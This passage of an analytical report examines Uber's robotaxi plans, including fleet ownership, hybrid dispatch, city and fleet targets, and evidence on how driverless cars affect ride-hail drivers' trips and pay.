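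There is much less sign that the work is changing. If the 700 robotaxis that Uber expected by the end of 2026 each made 25 trips a day, they would complete about 122,500 trips a week, or 0.04% of the 300 million weekly trips and deliveries on Uber's app. At that rate, all 120,000 vehicles that its partners have promised would make 21 million trips a week, or 7% of the current total. The share would be higher among rides alone, and much higher in the cities that get most of the cars, but most of Uber's business would still depend on people who bring their own vehicles.

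Buying robotaxis doesn't make Uber's drivers employees. If Uber hires fleet operators to clean and charge the cars, it will still be paying other businesses for work that a traditional taxi firm might do with its own staff.

For now, Uber is adding a second business to the gig model. How much it comes to resemble a taxi company depends on whether it keeps the cars.

### Can Uber sell the cars later?

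Uber has consistently said that it won't keep most of the cars. In August 2025, Khosrowshahi told investors that a "relatively modest part of our cash flow" would get the market started, after which banks and private equity firms would finance them. The following February, Uber said it intended to "remain asset-light" in the long term.

Khosrowshahi's model is the hotel company Marriott, which puts its name and booking system on buildings that mostly belong to property investors. The investors earn a return on the buildings, and Marriott earns fees. Similarly, Uber would find passengers for the robotaxis, and somebody else would own them. Khosrowshahi said some financial institutions already lend to Uber's fleet partners, which usually buy electric cars, and that those partners would move on to robotaxis.

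Walter Piecyk, an analyst at LightShed Partners, doubts that Uber's ownership of cars will be temporary. He told the Financial Times that the spending was "step one in a complete narrative change" and that Uber was "easing people into the concept" of owning fleets. Nick Jones of BNP Paribas said investors disagreed about whether they wanted Uber to operate fleets at all, and asked whether Uber could reverse course after becoming more capital-intensive.

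The Marriott comparison is weaker on how well the asset holds its value. A hotel can stand for decades on land that may gain value, and a new owner can rebrand it. A robotaxi wears out in a few years and depends on software that another company has to keep updating. If Nuro failed or stopped supporting the Lucids, an investor would own a fleet of heavily used electric cars with expensive sensors. The loans to fleet partners are limited evidence because an ordinary electric car, unlike a robotaxi, has many possible buyers if the borrower stops paying.

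Investors could protect themselves by asking Uber to guarantee their income. A fund that buys the $75,000 car might want $60 a day, enough to cover the $41 loss of value and leave a return. If it accepts $2.40 a trip, it gets its $60 when the car makes 25 trips. At 12 trips it gets $28.80, which doesn't cover the loss of value. A cautious fund would ask Uber to pay $60 every day, however many people ride. Uber could then truthfully say that it didn't own the car, but it would still be paying for the hours when the car has no riders.

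The terms of any sale therefore matter more than the sale itself. Khosrowshahi will have been largely right if outside investors buy robotaxis and accept payment by the trip. But if they insist on fixed payments, Uber will still carry much of the risk, even with the cars on someone else's books. As of August 2026, no deal had yet settled the argument.

Uber may also have less time than it wants to build the earnings records that lenders need. Szumski warned in November that if driver shortages outside the United States continue, Uber may have to introduce robotaxis faster than it otherwise would, which could make each one less profitable. Uber would then have to find buyers for more cars while showing them weaker results.

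## Uber's timeline for mixing human and driverless rides

Uber plans to run a hybrid network, in which one app sends each ride request to either a human driver or a robotaxi. In November 2025, Uber told investors that building this network was one of its six strategic priorities and would bring "unmatched flexibility and efficiencies". Some proposed laws would require such networks.

Uber expects to have just over 2,000 driverless cars on its app worldwide at the end of 2027, enough for about 0.1% of its trips.

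### How the app assigns a ride

Motional, a robotaxi developer majority-owned by Hyundai, put its cars on Uber in Las Vegas in March 2026 with a human operator at the wheel. Broderick (2026) reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* that the cars began running without operators on 2 December.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that riders who request an UberX, an Uber Comfort or the electric version of either may get a Motional robotaxi at no extra cost. The app tells them if they do, and they can accept it or switch to a human driver. Riders can improve their chances of getting a driverless car by opting in under "Ride Preferences", but they can't order one outright. Uber says it will add a dedicated option as the cars become more available and reliable.

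Uber can only make that offer under certain conditions:

- The trip has to start and end where the cars operate. Motional uses fixed pick-up points on the Strip, downtown and at the Town Square shopping area. It doesn't serve the airport, so a Motional car can't take anyone to a flight.
- The car has to be able to drive the route. According to AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), an article on a news-summary site, California regulators recently ordered Waymo off freeways over safety concerns. Without freeways, a long trip can take much longer by robotaxi.
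- The weather has to cooperate. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service on 23 November and blamed the weather. Khosrowshahi has also mentioned power cuts, which leave robotaxis facing dead traffic lights.
- A robotaxi has to be free nearby, which is unlikely in most places while fleets are small.

Cost may also influence whether Uber sends a robotaxi or a driver, since a robotaxi it has already paid for is cheaper to send. If no robotaxi can take the trip, a driver does. Uber can therefore open a robotaxi service in a city long before the cars can cover all of it, whereas a developer with only its own app has to turn away riders whose trips its cars can't make.

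### Why a fleet built for the evening sits idle at night

In August 2026 Uber told investors that robotaxi use is "sensitive to demand peaks and troughs", and it wants drivers to cover the peaks.

A hypothetical city shows why. Every car there, with or without a driver, can complete two trips an hour, and a robotaxi company wants to serve everyone.

| Time | Requests per hour | Cars needed | Idle cars in a fleet of 500 |
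|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 60 | 30 | 470 |
| 6 to 10 a.m. | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 300 | 150 | 350 |
| 4 to 8 p.m. | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 8 p.m. to midnight | 400 | 200 | 300 |

The company needs 500 robotaxis for the evening, and nearly all of them are parked at 3 a.m. Together they make 9,360 trips a day, or about 19 each.

Now suppose the company buys only 200. They can handle every request except in the four evening hours, when 300 drivers log on to take the rest. Each robotaxi now makes about 35 trips a day. (Real cars would manage fewer, because they have to charge and are often in the wrong part of town.)

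The 300 robotaxis that the company didn't buy would have made only eight trips a day each. A $75,000 car loses $41 in value a day, which would come to more than $5 a trip for those cars and about $1.20 a trip for the first 200. The drivers cost the company nothing during the other 20 hours of the day.

Drivers are even more useful when demand jumps for a few weeks, because few companies would buy a fleet of robotaxis for such a short period. More than 8 million tourists took Uber rides in host cities during the 2026 World Cup, and Uber says its service stayed reliable through the spikes.

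The plan works only if those 300 drivers turn up. In this example, the robotaxis take about three-quarters of the day's trips, including every trip outside the evening. Drivers who need a full day's income might stop driving, and Uber would then have to pay more for evening work or lose the fares.

### Could robotaxis cover the evening too?

A robotaxi that is idle most of the day can still be cheaper than a driver. At eight trips a day, the $75,000 car costs a little over $6 a trip in lost value and interest. A driver would get about $14 of a $20 fare, so the robotaxi is cheaper if its other costs, including the driving system, are less than about $8 a trip. If the price of the car fell to $50,000, that limit would rise to nearly $10.

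Idle cars at night are therefore a weaker argument for using human drivers than they first seem. The argument is strongest for the rarest peaks in demand, such as New Year's Eve or the end of a stadium concert, because a robotaxi that averaged only two trips a day would cost about $25 a trip, more than the whole fare.

A company can also reduce peak demand by changing its prices. If higher evening fares cut demand from 1,000 requests an hour to 700, 350 robotaxis could serve the city without any drivers. Some of the riders put off by the higher fares would travel later, and others would take a bus or use another app. Uber already offers a cheaper fare, Wait & Save, to people who are willing to wait for a car, and Khosrowshahi said on Uber's August call that it was growing very quickly.

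Waymo has become the largest American robotaxi company without any human drivers on its own app. Its growth shows that a driverless service can expand despite peaks in demand, though it doesn't show how many riders Waymo loses at busy times. Uber has an interest in the view that robotaxi services need human drivers at those times, because its drivers are what it can offer a developer that already has cars.

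The case for combining human drivers and robotaxis is strongest while robotaxis are expensive and riders can easily switch to a rival that has drivers. That case would weaken if robotaxis became cheaper, and Uber is trying to bring their price down.

### Uber's targets and its record

Uber has set targets for cities, for cars and eventually for its share of the world's driverless trips.

| Target | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
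|---|---|---|
| At least 10 cities | End of 2026 | At least 8 |
| As many as 15 cities | End of 2026 | At least 8, with the Bay Area delayed |
| About 700 fully driverless vehicles | End of 2026 | Due within weeks |
| More than 2,000 fully driverless vehicles | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Cars using Nvidia's system in Los Angeles and San Francisco | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Cars using Nvidia's system in 28 cities | 2028 | Not yet due |
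| Largest share of driverless trips worldwide | 2029 | Not yet due |

Uber set its target of autonomous vehicle deployments in at least 10 cities in remarks from November 2025, quoted in TheFly's *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. The company said it had already launched in Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin and Riyadh. For 2026 and 2027, it named Arlington, Dallas, Dubai, London, Los Angeles, Munich and the San Francisco Bay Area, and promised many more.

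By August 2026 Uber had raised the target to as many as 15 cities. Uber was live in seven, and Khosrowshahi listed the launches still to come that year: the Bay Area, Las Vegas, London, Tokyo and Zagreb, "and potentially more". The Las Vegas launch was for Zoox, and Uber had probably already counted the city because of Motional. If so, the list brought the total to 11, and Uber needed four more cities, which Khosrowshahi didn't name, to reach 15.

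London has since opened, bringing the total to at least eight if none of the original seven has closed. Tokyo and Zagreb would bring it to 10, and Uber would need five more to reach 15.

Uber and its partners had expected to open their Bay Area service, which will use Lucid's cars, to the public in 2026, according to AiSeek. They now plan to open it in the first quarter of 2027, after employees have tried it, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). They began testing the cars there without anyone at the wheel on 24 November (Moon, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, 2026).

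The first tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all well south of San Francisco. Lucid had not started building the cars for the commercial fleet but expected to begin within weeks. A delay of a few months is ordinary for a new robotaxi service, but this one affects the project to which Uber has publicly committed the most cars. Lucid's cheaper model has also been delayed.

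### Cities where someone still sits at the wheel

A city can count towards Uber's total even if every robotaxi there has a person ready to take over. Khosrowshahi said in August that Uber tracks launches "both with vehicle operators and then without". The fleet targets of 700 and 2,000, however, cover only fully driverless vehicles.

In early December, Uber's robotaxis in London still had a licensed driver in every car. Wayve, the developer there, needs further approval under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act before it can remove the drivers. AiSeek reported in late November that Avride, which supplies Uber's robotaxis in Dallas, also still used safety operators.

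Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta have nobody at the wheel. Las Vegas has two fully driverless services on Uber. Zoox joined the app on 16 November, and Motional removed its operators about two weeks later. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes Las Vegas as the first American city where Uber riders can get driverless cars from two developers.

Motional's history shows how long the move from supervised to driverless rides can take. It had been testing cars with Uber in Las Vegas since 2022, always with human monitors, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). During that time, Motional missed a launch deadline with Lyft, lost the backing of the parts maker Aptiv and cut about 40% of its staff. Hyundai invested another $1 billion, and Motional rebuilt its driving system around a single AI model.

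Motional removed the operators only about nine months after its rebuilt cars joined Uber's app. Other developers may be quicker or slower, but a launch with operators is a poor guide to when a city will need fewer drivers, because someone is still paid to sit at the wheel of each supervised robotaxi.

### From 700 cars to 2,000

Khosrowshahi gave the two fleet targets with Uber's results on 4 November 2026, but news outlets reported different deadlines for the second. ABC Bourse translated the deadline into French as "d'ici 2027", which usually means "by 2027". Insider Monkey's *Uber Expects More Than 2,000 Driverless Vehicles in 2027* gives it as "in 2027", and the German article *Kommerzielle Skalierung* (Trader-Zeitung, 2026) interprets it as the end of that year.

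Only the German reading makes sense, because Uber expects 700 vehicles at the end of 2026 and so can't also expect 2,000 at the start of 2027.

To get there, Uber and its partners have to add about 1,300 driverless cars in a year, or 25 a week. That is a small number for a car factory, but each car also needs permits, a depot and a driving system that works without supervision in its city.

Permits may not be the main obstacle everywhere. In August, Nevada approved permits for up to 7,000 robotaxis over 12 months in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. That is more than three times the fleet Uber hopes to have worldwide at the end of 2027. But industry sources expected no company to reach 7,000 in 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

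Uber's $50 million investment in Dubai will bring driverless rides to Jumeirah, Downtown Dubai and the city's financial district, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (2026).

The targets for 2028 are more ambitious. Cars with Nvidia's technology are due in two cities in 2027 and 28 cities by 2028, so nearly all of the launches would come in the second year. Rivian's robotaxis may also appear in 2028, "perhaps" in San Francisco and Miami, according to Khosrowshahi.

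Uber's most distant target is to handle the largest share of driverless trips worldwide by 2029. If each car made 25 trips a day, Uber would need almost 2,900 cars just to match the 500,000 paid rides a week that Waymo was giving in mid-2026. Uber doesn't expect to have that many cars even at the end of 2027, and Waymo is still growing. Uber could still catch up in 2028 and 2029 if its partners start delivering tens of thousands of cars, but it would probably also need several of those partners to succeed at once.

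### How many trips the cars would make

At 25 trips a day each, 2,000 robotaxis would make 350,000 trips a week, or about 0.1% of the roughly 300 million weekly trips on Uber's app. Even the promised 120,000 robotaxis would make 21 million, or 7%.

Khosrowshahi said in August that AVs were making "hundreds of thousands of trips per week", less than 0.5% of Uber's volume. He was probably comparing the whole robotaxi industry with Uber, though AiSeek took the figure to be the share of Uber's own trips that are driverless. Even 200,000 trips a week would take more than 1,100 cars at 25 trips a day each, and Uber expected to have only 700 by the end of the year. If he meant the whole industry, the driverless share of Uber's own trips would be far below 0.5%, and closer to 0.04% once the 700 cars are running.

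Uber's 300 million also includes deliveries, so the robotaxi share of rides alone would be larger. Customers spend almost as much on deliveries as on rides, and Uber says that the average delivery costs "multiples" more than the average ride. If a delivery costs at least twice as much, Uber must handle at least two rides for every delivery, or about 200 million rides a week. The 120,000 robotaxis would then provide roughly 7% to 10.5% of rides. Many of the rest would be on motorcycles in countries where robotaxis may not arrive for years.

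Uber's drivers and couriers as a group could have more work even after all 120,000 promised robotaxis arrived, if Uber kept growing at anything like its recent rate. Its trips rose 16% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's summary. That works out at about 43 million more trips a week than a year earlier, twice as many as the robotaxis could provide.

That growth would be little comfort to a driver in Las Vegas, because it includes meals in Madrid and motorcycle rides in São Paulo, while the robotaxis will go to a limited number of cities. Waymo won its 16% of the San Francisco market with a fleet that would be a tiny fraction of Uber's worldwide total.

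### How long Uber expects to need drivers

Khosrowshahi has told investors since at least August 2025 that Uber wants both drivers and robotaxis.

In August 2026, he said he expected the change to be gradual. He cited estimates that 20% of searches had already moved to AI, but said robotaxis would spread more slowly because they are physical and need regulators' approval. He also said lawmakers had real concerns about job losses, safety and congestion. He told analysts that Uber supported AVs, but that "sometimes you got to slow down" to get rules that last.

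None of these statements gives a year in which Uber would start needing fewer drivers or stop needing them altogether. Khosrowshahi also has commercial reasons to say that drivers and robotaxis will coexist for a long time. Uber would struggle to recruit drivers who expected to lose the work soon, and it needs robotaxi developers to believe that Uber's drivers make the vehicles more profitable.

Uber's target of going from 700 driverless cars to 2,000 would nearly triple its fleet in a year. If the fleet then tripled every year, Uber would have 6,000 driverless cars at the end of 2028, 18,000 at the end of 2029 and 54,000 at the end of 2030. The fleet would pass 120,000 during 2031, but that many cars would provide only about 7% as many trips as Uber provides today.

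This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and tripling a fleet every year would be very fast. The fleet could grow even faster if robotaxis became much cheaper. But Uber's published plans imply that human drivers will provide most of its rides worldwide into the 2030s, even if some cities switch to mostly driverless rides much sooner.

### Austin and Atlanta after Waymo opens its own app

Much of Uber's evidence that its app keeps robotaxis busy comes from Austin and Atlanta. Waymo supplies the cars there, and Uber's exclusive right to offer them ends when Waymo opens its own app in both cities in January 2028.

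An analyst asked Khosrowshahi about the partnership in August, weeks after Uber confirmed the news. Khosrowshahi called Waymo a "very, very important partner" and said he believed the two companies would still be operating in both cities in 2027. His answer fits the dates in Waymo's notice but doesn't cover 2028.

At first, riders will be able to book a Waymo through Uber or directly from Waymo. Waymo's current fleet stays on Uber until at least May 2028, so the companies will compete for passengers in the same cities for four months or more. Waymo will learn how many riders come to it directly and how much business it would lose by leaving Uber. It couldn't learn this in Phoenix because only about a dozen of its cars there were on Uber's app.

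If Waymo then withdraws, Uber's driverless fleet will shrink. For example, if 300 of the 2,000 cars Uber expects at the end of 2027 were Waymos in Austin and Atlanta, losing them would cut the fleet by 15%. The two cities would also drop out of Uber's city count unless another developer had launched there, which Uber says it will be free to arrange.

The robotaxis would stay on the streets and still compete with Uber's drivers. A rider might try Waymo first and open Uber only when the wait was too long or the destination was outside Waymo's area. Riders would still use both human and driverless rides, but they would switch between apps to do so.

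That would be worse for Uber than the current arrangement. In quiet hours, Waymo would have enough free cars to take many of the rides, and Uber would earn nothing from them. Uber would get the overflow in the evening, when it has to compete hardest for drivers.

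## What robotaxis do to drivers' work and pay

Uber doesn't employ its drivers, so when a robotaxi takes their work there is usually no dismissal for anyone to count. Displacement can instead take four forms:

- Drivers leave the app.
- Uber recruits fewer new drivers.
- Drivers get fewer trips, or wait longer between them.
- Drivers earn less per hour.

Robotaxis can reduce the number of trips each driver gets, the number of drivers, or both, depending on how many new drivers Uber recruits. In a hypothetical city, 10,000 drivers share 300,000 trips a week, or 30 each. Every year 3,000 of them quit for their own reasons and 3,000 newcomers replace them. Robotaxis then take 30,000 of the weekly trips. If Uber keeps recruiting at the old rate, each driver gets 27 trips, a loss of 10%. If Uber recruits only 2,000 people that year, 9,000 drivers share the remaining 270,000 trips and still get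 30 each. Their pay stays the same, but 1,000 fewer people have found work as drivers.

A driver's earnings can also change independently of the number of trips. A driver who drops from 30 trips to 27 earns as much as before if each trip pays 11% more, and a driver who keeps all 30 earns less if Uber cuts the pay for each one. Weekly income may not show a fall in hourly pay, because the driver may make up the difference by working longer.

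### Fewer new drivers

In June 2026 Khosrowshahi said that Uber was cutting back on recruitment in cities with robotaxis, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Is Recruiting Fewer Drivers in Cities With Robotaxis*. He presented this as a way to protect existing drivers, who would compete with fewer new drivers for trips. An Uber spokesperson gave another reason, saying the company was spending less on marketing to drivers in some cities because more people were joining on their own.

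If Khosrowshahi is right, robotaxis are already reducing the number of people who start driving, but by the spokesperson's account that number may not have fallen at all. Neither gave figures. In August Uber reported a record number of active drivers worldwide, but the number could still have fallen in Austin or Atlanta.

Khosrowshahi also said drivers in those two cities were busier and "making more money" than drivers in cities without robotaxis, because the cars seemed to bring more customers to the app. But slower recruitment could keep drivers busy even if robotaxis brought no new customers, and Austin's drivers may have earned more than others before the first Waymo arrived. Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), published a few weeks before he spoke, said only that earnings had "stayed consistent" in Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix.

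People may also avoid a job because they expect machines to take it over. Salman (2025) studied American truck drivers and found that employment and new commercial licences fell more in areas with greater exposure to autonomous vehicles. The drivers who stayed worked longer hours. The effect is probably weaker at Uber, because Uber drivers, unlike truck drivers, usually don't need a special licence, and someone who wants a few months of extra income has little reason to worry about robotaxis in 2031.

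### Pay and trips in five American cities

The most detailed public data come from Gridwise, which makes an app that helps drivers track their earnings and sells analyses of the data. Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* (2025) compares medians for July 2025 with those for July 2024.

| Change over the year | Pay per trip | Trips per hour | Pay per hour | Monthly earnings |
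|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | +0.4% | −9.9% | −4.7% | −18.4% |
| San Francisco | −3.1% | −5.1% | −6.9% | +7.8% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | −5.3% | −7.0% |
| Phoenix | −2.4% | +0.9% | −3.8% | −9.0% |
| United States | +3.4% | −2.7% | +1.0% | +8.0% |

Los Angeles looks most like a city where robotaxis took trips from drivers. Waymo opened there in November 2024, and drivers' trips per hour fell almost four times as fast as the national figure. Monthly earnings fell much more than hourly pay, which implies that the typical driver also worked about 14% fewer hours. In San Francisco the same calculation implies about 16% more hours, so drivers there took home more each month while earning less for each hour. (Medians don't divide exactly, so both figures are rough.)

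Austin and Phoenix don't fit that explanation, because drivers in both cities completed slightly more trips per hour but earned less for each one. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* notes that Austin had only about 100 Waymos at the time. They would have made about 2,500 trips a day at 25 each, probably too few to lower pay across the city by 5%. Phoenix has had a full commercial Waymo service since 2020, so a one-year comparison there can show only the effect of a growing fleet, not of Waymo's arrival.

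Gridwise (2026) added Atlanta and extended the data to the end of 2025. Trips per hour fell by 5.32% in the cities with robotaxis and by 2.56% nationwide. Hourly pay rose about 2% nationally but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, though not in Austin or Atlanta. According to Quartz, hourly base pay, which excludes bonuses, fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco, so bonuses probably kept total hourly pay in Austin from falling.

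Uber acknowledged in its paper that drivers in San Francisco and Los Angeles spent less of their time on trips and earned less per hour in 2025. It blamed competition from services that have only robotaxis, and contrasted the two cities with Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix, where Waymos were on Uber's app. The paper gives no earnings figures for any of the five cities.

So few Waymos in Phoenix ever took bookings through Uber that the city belongs with San Francisco and Los Angeles. Gridwise found that hourly pay fell in Phoenix too. Pay therefore fell in all three cities where Waymo mostly used its own app, and held up in Austin and Atlanta, where it didn't. But Waymo has also been in the first three cities longer and has a large share of their markets. Drivers in Austin and Atlanta may have done better simply because they had fewer robotaxis to compete with.

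### More recent data look better for drivers

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2024. In San Francisco, drivers earned 16% more per quarter. The median price for riders stayed at $16.95, but the fee Uber and Lyft kept fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip, which left up to $1.46 more for the driver.

Across the five cities, the median fee fell from $2.61 to $2.25 a trip, while nationwide it rose 19.2% to $3.54. Drivers' average bonus and incentive pay in the five cities rose from 91 cents to $1.61 a trip.

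Competition from Waymo could explain these changes. Uber and Lyft may be taking a smaller share of each fare so that they can hold fares down and still pay enough to keep drivers. Robotaxis would then raise pay per trip even as they took some of the trips. But that share fell by only 3.3% in Los Angeles, where Waymo is a serious competitor, and by 28.7% in Atlanta, where Waymo's cars bring Uber business. Gridwise cautions that its comparison cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other local causes.

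Higher quarterly earnings don't prove that San Francisco's drivers earned more per hour, because they may have worked longer, as they apparently did in the year to July 2025. Pay was also rising elsewhere. Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft* puts drivers' average national pay at $24.41 per working hour in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.3% from a year earlier, partly because more riders chose expensive services.

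Los Angeles still looks worse for drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, October 2026) reported Gridwise's finding that the city's drivers had been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

Solo, a second earnings app, reported different results. Earnings from rides and deliveries combined rose 0.9% in Atlanta in 2025 and fell 0.1% in San Francisco, 1.8% in Austin and 2.0% in Phoenix. They fell by an average of 0.75% in those four cities and about 1.8% in the other 11 on Solo's list. Denver had the largest fall, 7.9%. Including deliveries would hide some of the harm from robotaxis, which mostly carry passengers, and the list leaves out Los Angeles. But the figures show that drivers' pay can fall sharply for reasons other than robotaxis.

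### Fuel, fares and the number of drivers

**Fuel** costs affect what drivers keep but not the pay that Gridwise measures, which is before costs. One driver complained on The Rideshare Guy that petrol prices had risen almost 40% since the Iran war. If petrol rose from $3.00 to $4.20 a gallon, a driver who burned a gallon an hour would lose $1.20 an hour, about 5% of average national hourly pay. Hourly pay fell by about as much in Austin and in Los Angeles in the year to July 2025. A driver's take-home pay could therefore have dropped because of fuel prices rather than Waymo. The Atlanta drivers' union has no combined data on its members' losses, but it told Axios that higher costs might have contributed to them (*Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, 2026).

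Expensive fuel can even raise measured pay. If it makes some drivers give up, those who remain get more trips per hour.

Uber has not published enough to show how much of each fare cut in Los Angeles and San Francisco was a response to Waymo. If Uber's insurance savings would have led it to make the same cuts anyway, robotaxis did not cause any resulting loss of pay. But if Uber cut fares to stop riders from switching to Waymo, any resulting loss is an effect of robotaxis, even for a driver who never lost a trip to one. The effect on drivers also depends on how much of a fare cut the companies absorb. In San Francisco, Uber and Lyft seem to have absorbed a good deal of it.

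**The number of drivers** may be the most important of the three. If 5% more people drive and demand stays the same, each gets about 5% fewer trips. Uber said in June that more people were signing up to drive, at a time of rising unemployment and living costs. The USC Schaeffer Center describes the entertainment industry in Los Angeles as already struggling. Some of the industry's workers may have turned to driving, though Gridwise's data cannot confirm it.

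The same centre surveyed 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026 and found that only a small minority used driverless ride services. Robotaxis alone are therefore unlikely to have caused an 18.4% fall in the typical driver's monthly earnings by July 2025, when Waymo had been open there for eight months.

Trips per hour fell 5.32% in the five cities, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to robotaxis, because trips per hour also fell 2.56% across the country, where most places had none. Subtracting the national fall roughly removes causes that affect every city and gives a better starting estimate of about 2.8 percentage points. That figure still includes the effects of anything else that set the five cities apart, such as tourism, weather or a local surge in new drivers. A stronger test would compare drivers inside Waymo's service areas with drivers just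 outside them, week by week as the boundaries moved. Uber has the trip records to do this, and it promised in its paper to support research on individual markets.

### Do drivers leave?

Of the effects on drivers, quitting because of robotaxis has the least evidence. None of the earnings trackers has published a count of drivers who have done so, and one would be difficult to produce. Many drivers quit within a year anyway, and someone who goes from ten hours a week to two has mostly left but still appears as active. The shorter hours in Los Angeles may be a sign of drivers partly leaving in this way.

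UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a simulation of how an exodus of drivers could happen. Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin recreated New York's ride-hailing market from 1.1 million trips made between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. on workdays in January 2020. They started with 13,000 human drivers, who could serve 93% of requests, then added robotaxis and predicted how drivers would respond.

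Because the company had already paid for the robotaxis, it gave them priority. Drivers earned less and left faster than the company added cars to replace them, so more riders couldn't get a ride. Once service became bad enough, the company favoured drivers again to keep them on the road. When it had enough robotaxis, it went back to favouring them, and eventually it had no drivers left. At that point, 9,000 robotaxis served 84% of requests.

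Castro and his colleagues modelled a company that puts its own profit first, and their simulation predicted drivers' decisions rather than observing them. Uber could choose to send more trips to drivers, and other research suggests that robotaxis might even benefit drivers under some dispatching rules. Still, the study identifies a cause of displacement that could not have shown up in pay data from 2025, because Uber did not yet own a fleet it had reason to favour.

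### Wuhan

*A Comparative Study of Robotaxi Implementation in San Francisco and Wuhan* (Lin, Dong and Tang, 2025) found that Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan, in central China, had expanded faster than Waymo's in San Francisco and covered a larger area. The paper attributes this more to government policy and support than to technology.

Even so, robotaxis were only a small part of the trade when Wuhan's drivers began to worry about them. Fortune (2024) reported an estimate of 24,000 cab drivers in the city. Reuters' *China’s drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers* quotes Liu Yi, a part-time driver, as saying "everyone will go hungry". Liu had started driving in 2024 because construction work had slowed. If many other building workers did the same, drivers' incomes would have fallen even without robotaxis.

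Economists have tried to separate the effect of robotaxis on drivers' income from that of a slump in construction. They used more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers to compare how incomes changed for those exposed to Apollo Go and for others, a method called difference-in-differences. They estimated that robotaxis cut drivers' average daily income by 10.9% in the short run. A construction slump would bias this estimate only if it affected one group of drivers more than the other.

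This is better evidence of cause than Gridwise's comparisons, and the estimated loss is larger than any fall in hourly pay that Gridwise found in the four American cities in July 2025. But daily income can fall because drivers work fewer hours as well as because they earn less per hour. And the estimate is for traditional taxi drivers, who may be less able than Uber drivers to switch to delivering food or to work at other times.

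### One robotaxi, four drivers

Uber's estimate that one robotaxi replaces about four drivers became public in May 2026. Javi Correoso, who leads the company's American policy team, gave the figure at a roundtable of the District of Columbia's council, according to The Next Web's *Uber lost the self-driving race. Now it wants to write the rules*. Ride AI, a newsletter, dates the remark to that month. Uber's policy paper, which Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) covered on 8 May, gives the same figure with a short explanation.

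Uber estimates that one robotaxi in California does the work of about four drivers, because the "vast majority" of drivers there work part-time while a robotaxi is online for most of the day. A "driver" in this estimate is therefore a typical Californian on Uber's app, not someone working full-time. Uber's paper does not give that person's hours, the number of trips the robotaxi makes or the way Uber combined the two. It does report that, worldwide, 61% of drivers and couriers use Uber for fewer than 20 hours a week, and 85% for fewer than 40.

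Gridwise's national averages help check the estimate. Drivers earned $15.78 per trip and $24.41 per working hour, which implies about 1.5 trips an hour. A robotaxi that makes 25 trips a day completes 175 a week, which would take human drivers about 117 hours, or 29 hours each for four drivers. If the robotaxi makes only 12 trips a day, as Uber's estimates suggest for Los Angeles, the four would work 14 hours each. Part-time drivers could work either amount, so the estimate is plausible.

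One robotaxi can replace several drivers mostly because it works a longer day. In Castro's simulation, each robotaxi served only about 30% more requests than each human-driven car over the same two hours. Castro and his colleagues use an example of one robotaxi replacing three drivers, close to the 2.9 calculated above for people who drive 40 hours a week.

By this estimate, the 2,000 driverless cars Uber expects at the end of 2027 would do the work of 8,000 drivers, and the 120,000 vehicles its partners have promised would do the work of 480,000. The next table shows how these totals depend on the hours a driver works, assuming that each robotaxi makes 25 trips a day and that human drivers would otherwise have made all those trips.

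| Hours each driver works per week | Drivers replaced by one robotaxi | By 2,000 | By 120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.9 | 5,800 | 350,000 |
| 29 (Uber's ratio) | 4 | 8,000 | 480,000 |
| 20 | 5.8 | 11,700 | 700,000 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 23,300 | 1.4 million |

The amount of lost work is the same in every row. The fewer hours each driver works, the more drivers are affected, but each loses less income. Someone who drives ten hours a week on top of another job may barely notice the loss, while someone who drives 40 hours could lose their whole living. The number of drivers replaced is therefore a poor measure of hardship unless it is paired with the hours they worked.

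The 480,000 would be 4.7% of Uber's 10.2 million drivers and couriers, but that many people would not have to leave. Suppose a city has 20,000 drivers and gets 1,000 robotaxis, which do the work of 4,000 drivers. Then 4,000 drivers could quit, all 20,000 could lose a fifth of their trips, or Uber could recruit 4,000 fewer people over a few years. Uber expects its more casual drivers in cities like San Francisco to suffer most. It expects others to work longer, or at different times and places, to earn the same.

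Uber published the estimate while arguing that Waymo should not be allowed to enter cities unless human drivers work on the same app. The ratio also applies to Uber's own robotaxis. If Uber's app keeps them busier, as the company tells investors, each car does more of the work that drivers would have done. Uber responds that a network with drivers needs fewer robotaxis and can add them more slowly. That would reduce the total number of drivers displaced, but not the number displaced by each car.

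### Does the market grow enough to spare drivers?

Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, so their rides take no work from drivers. The calculation so far counts those rides as lost to drivers. If they made up a quarter of robotaxi rides, 2,000 cars would displace 6,000 drivers instead of 8,000, and 120,000 cars would displace 360,000 instead of 480,000.

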